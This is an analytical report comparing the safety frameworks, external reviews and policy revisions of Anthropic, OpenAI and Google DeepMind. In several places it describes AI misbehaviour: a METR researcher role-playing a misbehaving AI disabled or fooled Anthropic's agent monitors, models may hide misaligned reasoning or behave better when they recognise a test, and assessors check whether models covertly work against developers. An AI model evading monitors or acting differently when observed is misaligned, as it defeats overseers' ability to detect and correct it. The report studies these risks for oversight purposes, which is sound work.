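| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
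| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

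These promises push Anthropic towards stronger safeguards, but their conditions are demanding. The promise to match competitors no longer applies if even one of them is careless. The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead lapses once Anthropic stops believing it is ahead, so a rival's progress could lower what Anthropic requires of itself without any change to its policy or its model. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. These conditions may soon matter in practice, given Anthropic's November disclosure about the automated research threshold.

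OpenAI has the most explicit permission to loosen. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area of risk. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
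- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

When OpenAI added this clause in April 2025, critics saw the start of a race to the bottom. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who took the clause as a signal that nothing OpenAI says about safety is "carved in stone". This criticism is somewhat unfair. Two companies that both followed the clause could not take turns undercutting each other, because each would have to stay safer than the other. The clause also requires public notice, which is a better safeguard than most of what the three frameworks require for other changes.

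The clause offers much less protection when the competitor has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI can then easily remain more protective than the competitor. The protection then depends on OpenAI's own judgment that it is not adding meaningful risk. OpenAI requires no extra approval in this case beyond what it usually requires to use the clause.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. It tells the SAG to consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the safeguards on them, whenever the group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The SAG could therefore accept a weaker filter partly because a competitor's filter is weak, and OpenAI might conclude that it had not lowered any requirement and had nothing to announce.

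Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent resembles this second route. When it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it can consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It gives the example that if similarly capable models are available with few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It allows the same kind of comparison for the security of a model's weights. It does not promise to stay safer than the competitor, to announce that it used the argument, or to get approval from anyone beyond its usual governance function. For models that could automate AI research or escape human control, it does not list competitors' models among the factors for judging safeguards on use, but it still allows the comparison for security.

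### Has any company used these arguments?

None of the three companies appears to have announced that it loosened a safeguard because of a competitor. This is reasonably good evidence that OpenAI has not used its clause, which requires a public acknowledgement. It is weak evidence that Google DeepMind has not loosened a safeguard for this reason, because it can weigh competitors' models in any misuse assessment without telling anyone.

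In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". Its August Risk Report discusses both marginal and absolute risk, which Mowshowitz welcomed. But Anthropic had little need to rely on marginal risk for at least one major threat. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, according to The Next Web, up from very low in February.

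### Relaxing a biology classifier

A more ordinary case shows how the duties work together. Suppose each company has a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and screens its use with a classifier, a separate model that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Of every million requests about biology, 100 are dangerous. The classifier blocks 95 of those, but it also blocks about 50,000 harmless requests, many of them from students and scientists. Staff propose making it less sensitive, so that it would block only 10,000 harmless requests and 93 dangerous ones. (These numbers are invented.)

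The proposal is reasonable. It would let through 40,000 additional harmless requests and two additional dangerous ones. But if the company made five such changes and compared each only with the version just before it, the number of dangerous requests getting through would triple, from 5 to 15.

A company can sometimes avoid the trade-off with a better classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company revised the written rules behind the classifier for one of its Claude models, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. The new version blocks far fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic checked that it still generally caught harmful ones. But staff may still want to make a classifier less sensitive when further retraining can't improve it.

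| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Probably the RSO, if this counts as a "relevant" deployment decision | The chief executive or a designee, after the SAG's advice, if the Safeguards Report no longer applies; otherwise not specified | The "appropriate governance function", if the safety case changes materially; otherwise not specified |
| What must the company write down? | The change and its effect on risk, if noteworthy | A new Safeguards Report and the SAG's reasoning, if the old report no longer applies | An updated safety case, if the change is material |
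| Who hears about it? | The board, the LTBT and staff, through the next Risk Report | The SAG, if it reviews the change; employees can ask for a summary, and the board's safety committee can demand information | The governance function, if the change is material |
| What does the public see? | An entry in the Risk Report, perhaps redacted and months later | Possibly nothing until the next major release | Possibly nothing until the next safety report or model card |

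Most of these duties apply only if someone decides the change is noteworthy or material. A change that makes a safeguard block two fewer requests in every hundred might not qualify at any of the three companies. All three have signed the EU code, so they should also tell the AI Office about any change large enough to undermine their case for a model's safety, but this one probably would not be large enough.

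Anthropic has one rule that applies even when a change isn't noteworthy. It promises to keep its classifiers "at least as robust as" its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained from written rules. Staff must therefore compare a proposed change with a fixed standard as well as with last month's settings, which is the right defence against a series of small steps. But the promise is ambiguous. If today's classifier is much better than the original, Anthropic may have a lot of room to loosen it, although it also promises "equally or more robust measures over time", which could mean that it can never make its safeguards less robust. And "robust" may refer to how well a classifier resists jailbreaks, in which case one that covers fewer subjects could be just as robust.

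OpenAI's required level for each safeguard could serve the same purpose if the company did not lower it whenever a safeguard fell short. Outsiders cannot check whether it does, because OpenAI does not promise to publish the levels. Google DeepMind publishes evaluation results and plans for safeguards in its safety reports, with summaries in model cards, but its framework sets no fixed minimum for a classifier.

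Now suppose the staff add that a competitor's model already answers the same questions. At Anthropic, this should not justify going below the minimum, because the minimum is part of what the company expects to do regardless of what other companies do. Above the minimum, the board and the LTBT could become involved if the argument played a major role in approving the Risk Report. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly if it lowered its required level, but perhaps not if the SAG counted the competitor's model as part of the baseline. Google DeepMind could treat the competitor's model as one more reason to find the risk acceptable.

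A company has good reasons not to announce every adjustment. It may need to fix a faulty filter within hours, and attackers could learn from a detailed notice which requests now get through. But the company could test each new classifier on the same secret set of dangerous requests and publish only whether the share blocked has fallen since the model's release. Attackers would learn very little from this, and the public would see a decline even if each step was too small to report.

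## Who outside the company checks, and what have they found?

An outside group can test a model, for example to see whether it helps a novice plan a biological attack. It can review the company's argument that the risk is low and judge whether the evidence supports it. It can also audit the company to check whether staff did what the framework required. Each check can miss problems that another would catch. For example, a model may pass every test even though the company ignores its own rules, and an audit may find no violations even though the company's risk argument is weak.

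METR tests models and reviews risk arguments, and it has also tested safeguards. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before their release. METR (2026) described how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. But METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

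Audits are much rarer, and Anthropic is the only one of the three companies that clearly promises one.

### What each framework promises

| Check | Anthropic's RSP | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind's FSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Outside tests "as appropriate", with results in the Risk Report | If OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and good testers are available | No apparent commitment |
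| Reviewing the risk argument | Required for some heavily redacted Risk Reports, and whenever the LTBT asks | Optional: the SAG can ask independent experts for an opinion | No apparent commitment |
| Auditing compliance | About once a year | No apparent commitment | No apparent commitment; the yearly review is internal |

All three companies have signed the EU code, so they must have independent evaluators test the models it covers, unless an exception applies. The code therefore commits Google DeepMind to outside testing more firmly than its own framework does. OpenAI's own commitment applies under a certain condition, but OpenAI decides when that condition is met. Anthropic's condition is more specific, though it also depends partly on the company's judgment.

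### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must get a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version is also "significantly redacted". Both conditions must hold. A public version is significantly redacted if it leaves out so much important information that a reader could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with it.

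The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the LTBT can judge that a report is significantly redacted, and the wording suggests that any one of them is enough. There is no such list for the other condition, that a model has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic is slow to conclude that it has, it delays the review most likely to challenge its judgment. The LTBT can request a review of any Risk Report without waiting for that conclusion, but it had not used that power as of the August 2026 report.

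Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the LTBT must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience in evaluating dangerous capabilities, including how such evaluations can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on it and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also cannot have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic, such as a family member or partner.

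Within a week of giving the report to the board and the LTBT, Anthropic sends it to the reviewers and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report, so a critical review may come too late to affect the decisions based on it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing reviews before the board and the LTBT consider the report.

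The reviewers get much more information than the public. Anthropic can withhold text from them only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the text is sensitive. It can divide the report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. This makes it easier to find suitable experts, but it could mean that nobody outside the company sees the whole argument.

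Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they say where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. They also say whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redaction is relevant to a disagreement. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

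Anthropic does not promise to answer a review or follow its recommendations. A reviewer could therefore find the same weakness in three reports in a row without Anthropic breaking its policy. Publishing a short response to each recommendation would make it much more awkward for Anthropic to leave the weakness unfixed.

### The yearly audit

Anthropic also promises to have a third party review, about once a year, whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could check, for example, whether Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time and updated the board every quarter, but would not judge whether the reports were right about the risk.

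That limit is sensible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI safety. Companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider can clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. But an outsider with access to the right records can already check whether a company met a deadline or told its board about a complaint.

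It is therefore disappointing that Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of any such audit. It first promised them in October 2024, so about two should have taken place by December 2026. They may have happened without the public knowing, since the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the findings or even announce that a review is complete. The public account of Anthropic's compliance in the first year came from the company itself.

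### METR's first three reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic began with a report that Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described as practice for possible future duties under the company's policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

METR published its review on the same day, 28 October 2025. It had seen redacted and unredacted drafts of the report and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. It also agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about its ability to catch a model reasoning towards bad behaviour. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that this did not cover simple reasoning, and that the model could in theory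 be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR still considered this unlikely, partly because of the model's limited abilities.

METR said at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. This matters for interpreting all of these reviews, because METR depended heavily on what Anthropic chose to show it.

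In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak. Its main worry was that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, which is known as evaluation awareness. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

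METR's third review, in May 2026, was the most critical. It covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had miscounted too, treating one missing answer as a negative one. The mistake made the model look safer, and one answer counts for more in a small survey.

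METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI might substantially speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. This objection looks better in hindsight, since METR's main finding at Anthropic six months later was this kind of acceleration.

METR nevertheless accepted the report's conclusion, because its own evaluations had since indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field and there were no public reports of the model doing so. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely only on Anthropic's evidence.

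In both the March and May reviews, METR's agreement rested partly on what had happened after release. In March it said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. A company that gets used to weak arguments whose conclusions happen to prove right is drifting much as NASA did. METR guarded against this by publishing separate verdicts on the conclusion and the argument, so that agreeing with the conclusion did not excuse a weak argument for it.

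### The reviews of the August 2026 Risk Report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next Risk Report, on quite different terms.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its feedback, none of which affected their conclusions. But a veto gives a company influence even if it never uses it, because reviewers know they need its permission to publish. Anthropic's policy on external reviews lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, so if an external review became compulsory, one on these terms should not satisfy the policy.

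METR's review of the section on automated research, published on 5 November, came out of a much deeper investigation. METR judged the risk low but thought the early warning threshold had plausibly already been crossed. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted text.

The differences between the public and private versions of the Risk Report show why it matters who sees the full text. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private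 figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic's public statement accurately summarized its best guess. But the company's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress, so readers would have wanted to know how close the estimate was to that threshold.

Both reviews came out at least seven weeks after the report. Anthropic's 30-day target did not bind METR, and a deep investigation takes time, but Anthropic had a newer model, Opus 5.5, by late September. A company that releases models this often may release another before the public learns what was wrong with the last risk assessment.

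### How fast is Anthropic's research accelerating?

The investigation behind the November review also produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR did the work. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the project.

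METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

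The public evidence is too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of exactly two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the same public assessment and thought Anthropic had crossed it, but had not worked on the project or seen the unredacted version.

METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Publishing the redacted evidence might have narrowed the disagreement, but METR cautioned that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have produced agreement.

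If the danger is that AI research speeds up too much, Anthropic has a good reason not to publish information that would help speed it up. But the same information is commercially valuable, so an outsider cannot tell whether a given redaction is meant to reduce the danger or to protect the company's business. Much the same could happen in a compulsory review under Anthropic's policy, since reviewers must protect confidential information there too. The public would get an independent verdict but might have to take most of the evidence for it on trust.

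Cotra objects that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgments that nobody else can examine. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as a necessary condition for getting the assessment at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Legislators could read the evidence without competitors seeing it, but they would need technical help to understand it.

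### What did Anthropic change?

METR's work has most clearly affected the documents it reviewed. Anthropic revised the October 2025 report several times in response to METR's questions, and sent METR a new version of the Opus 4.6 report on 3 March, about three weeks after the first. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the section on automated research after the May review. Even taking those expected changes into account, METR found the argument inadequate in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

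In both March and May, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised texts and told readers to use the review of the original. This is useful because if a company could fix its report before the only review came out, readers would never learn what the company had been willing to approve on its own.

Anthropic has also given METR much better access, though this followed security incidents and public pressure more than any particular review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a specialist in biological risks, and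 Accenture, a consulting firm.

It is less clear whether METR affected Anthropic's position on the research threshold. In early November, just before METR published its review, Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed that it had met it. The timing suggests the review may have played a part, but Anthropic based its decision on forecasts for future models, and no public evidence shows that the review prompted it.

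### Four companies under one set of terms

METR has also reviewed several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked it which non-public information could be disclosed, and then wrote a single public report.

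None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a courtesy draft a week before publication and made only minor edits and additions in response. In METR's October review of Anthropic, by contrast, the company held a veto. The assessment also covered a period of time instead of a particular release, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by keeping its best model for internal use.

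The weak point was that any company could withdraw without the public being told, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its information. The public knows that four companies took part, but would not know if a fifth had withdrawn after seeing an unflattering draft. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

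METR was unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. None of this breaks a rule about financial interests, because a reviewer can refuse all payment and still need the company to invite it back.

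### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

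The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower than Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and to test its monitoring.
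- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.
- **Goodfire**, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as looking a lot like contract work. The work of the other three is closer to independent assessment. But none of the four appears to have the job of checking whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework.

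Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the pilot's terms. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

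Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. This is a large gap, because a company's most capable model is often one it has not released. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

The rules on talking to staff are more restrictive. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, unless it involves the company first. If an approved engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a required test, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but OpenAI can still prevent Apollo from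 publishing an inconvenient account when the only evidence is what someone said.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but it intends to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

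It is too early to judge the results, since Transluce's six weeks were not due to start until early December. The public could learn a good deal from the pilots about whether OpenAI's tests and monitoring work, but outsiders still depend mostly on OpenAI's own account of whether it complies with its framework.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced an embedded programme like those at Anthropic and OpenAI, or to have published an outside review of any of its safety cases. However, METR lists it among the companies that have helped pilot METR's risk assessments, and Google gave METR access to its most capable internal model for the *Frontier Risk Report*.

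METR's report is good evidence that Google will open its systems to an outside group. But METR chose not to compare companies, so the report provides little information about how Google's safeguards differ from those of other companies. No outsider has publicly examined a Google safety case the way METR examined Anthropic's survey. A counting error like Anthropic's could therefore remain in a Google safety case if Google's own reviewers missed it.

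## How has Anthropic changed its policy since 2023?

Anthropic has changed the rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times, including five times between February and July 2026. It does not appear to have released a version after 3.4 by early December. These changes matter because outside reviewers can only hold a company to the rules in force at the time.

From the first version on, Anthropic tied its safeguards to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and more capable models had to meet higher levels. ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and mainly addressed models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, and later explained that it had hoped to define them once it better understood what more capable models could do.

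### The main changes

The old rules, new rules and reasons in this table come mostly from the log at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In the last column, "loosened" means Anthropic could train or release a model with weaker safeguards, less testing or less preparation than before.

| Version | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
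| 2.0 (Oct 2024) | A model that could copy itself and survive on its own needed stronger safeguards | Such a model needs more testing, and Anthropic speeds up its preparations | This level of ability does not call for ASL-3 | Loosened |
| 2.0 | No threshold for AI that advances AI research | A new threshold | Progress could outpace Anthropic's ability to assess risks | Tightened |
| 2.0 | Full assessment after three months of improvements to a model | After six months | Frequent deadlines left less time for better tests | Loosened |
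| 2.0 | Tests specified in advance | An argument that the model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests go out of date and can miss new risks | Mixed |
| 2.0 | ASL-2 security covered distillation, which means training a copy on a model's answers | ASL-2 security no longer covers it | Models at this level are not yet dangerous enough | Loosened |
| 2.1 (Mar 2025) | Define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Loosened |
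| 2.1 | One threshold for AI research | Two, plus one for helping states' weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Mostly clarified |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state | These insiders add little to the relevant risks | Loosened |
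| 3.0 (Feb 2026) | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Public goals, Risk Reports and promises that depend on competitors | A careful company that pauses alone may leave careless ones to set the pace | Loosened, with more disclosure |
| 3.1 (Apr 2026) | Unclear what it means for AI to double the pace of progress | It means progress in AI's abilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Clarified, at the more demanding reading |
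| 3.2 (Apr 2026) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could not require an external review | It can | None in the log | Tightened |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Earlier threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | A revised threshold | To match the threat more closely | Unclear |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Unclear whether AI could meet the research threshold while overall progress stayed level | It could not | A level trend may well stay level | Clarified, at the more demanding reading |

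In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic replaced several numbers with judgments. It had promised to use 1% of compute to draw out a model's full ability in testing, and to keep a sixfold margin between current models and a dangerous threshold. It now promised to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further progress would change the results. Anthropic said, plausibly, that the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise margin, but an outsider can check a sixfold margin much more easily than an informal estimate.

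In 2026, Anthropic went further and stopped defining future safety levels by lists of controls, which it had found too rigid. It now describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. The threshold for automated research is an exception, since Anthropic defined it in more detail in versions 2.1, 3.1 and 3.4.

### Version 2.2 and the insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on May 14, 2025, days before the company first put ASL-3 safeguards into use. Under the new version, ASL-3 security no longer had to protect a model's weights from an employee with the skill and access to steal them, even one acting alone.

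Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that called for ASL-3. For biological and chemical weapons, it worried most about large numbers of people using a model without its filters. It thought a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the filters on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the model, so protecting against them would not change the risk much. For automated research, the danger was an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require stealing the weights.

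The second reason is convincing, but the first depends on what the thief does. An employee who sold the weights to one group would add few users, but one who posted them online would give everyone a model without filters. Anthropic can usually fix a jailbreak, but it could not take back leaked weights. Such a leak is less likely because few people could steal the weights, but it would do just as much harm.

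The timing also invites suspicion. Anthropic's rules at the time required it to implement the ASL-3 safeguards before deploying a model that had passed the relevant threshold. Anthropic does not appear to have said whether it could have met the earlier standard in time. If it could not, it changed the rule to fit its practice, as NASA did with the O-rings. If it could, the change made little difference to the launch. On its policy page, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote", but it affected who could steal a model that Anthropic was treating as potentially dangerous.

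### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The promise had an exception for dangerous competitors, but outsiders could easily take it as a promise to stop development. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West, who co-directs a research institute that studies the AI industry, described it as a promise that if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, it "would stop building them".

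After the rewrite, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against known kinds of biological and chemical weapons, whatever its competitors do. The rewrite mainly loosened the rules for more dangerous models that Anthropic had not yet built.

In its announcement, Anthropic argued that the old policy had partly worked. The need to meet ASL-3 had pushed its staff to build better classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic gave three reasons for a new approach:

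- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act. Instead, policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
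- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** RAND describes the highest level on its security scale as "currently not possible". Reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose. That deserves some credit, since a company that only wanted to avoid criticism might have preferred to keep the promise by quietly weakening what it required.

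Anthropic's argument that its thresholds were ambiguous is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had passed one, it took the cautious view and applied the safeguards. The thresholds therefore seem to have restrained Anthropic but failed to persuade governments. The argument that some safeguards are impossible is stronger, but it applies most clearly to RAND's highest security level. For automated research, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to the level below, and it did not argue specifically that this level was out of reach. It could perhaps have kept a firm promise there.

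In the commentary *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky now defends the move away from "hard commitments". He worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the basic idea of responsible scaling policies. One of his goals was to create "forcing functions", since a company's staff have a reason to build certain safeguards quickly if the company says it would be unsafe to train a certain model without them.

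Anthropic hopes that the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap will have the same effect, and there is a little evidence that they do. By 2 April, five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic had met two of them. It had launched ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. But launching a research project is much easier than making a model secure. Missing a goal can embarrass executives but does not stop a release, so they probably give these goals less attention than they would give a deadline that could hold up a product.

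GovAI valued the roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency, but noted that both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It thought whether the rewrite did more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted.

Chris Painter of METR worried that danger could build up gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. Such a buildup would be a clear case of drift. Crossing a threshold was supposed to force a decision under the old policy, but under the new one Anthropic can describe a slightly higher risk in each report and find each time that the benefits justify it.

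On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a much harsher statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the dropped promise to pause, according to The Next Web. The old policy also allowed Anthropic to race as long as its safeguards kept up, but the company was supposed to stop if they didn't, so dropping that promise makes the accusation harder to answer.

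### What the log leaves out

Anthropic's log, at least as it now stands, does not record every loosening of the policy. Anthropic wrote that the long entry for October 2024 covered only "the most notable changes". The entry does not mention that Anthropic broadened the exception for competitors, which GovAI's account shows it had previously reserved for an extreme emergency. This change was arguably more important than several that Anthropic did list.

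In March 2025, Anthropic recorded in the log that it had dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance. But it left this out of the summary on its policy page, where it described "minor updates" and listed only additions and clarifications.

The largest gap is for version 3.0, where the log only links to the announcement. In the announcement, Anthropic explained why strict requirements had become hard to meet but did not say plainly that it was dropping the promise to pause. Anthropic is more direct in the introduction to the current policy, where it acknowledges that the earlier version committed it to reducing its own risk regardless of what others did.

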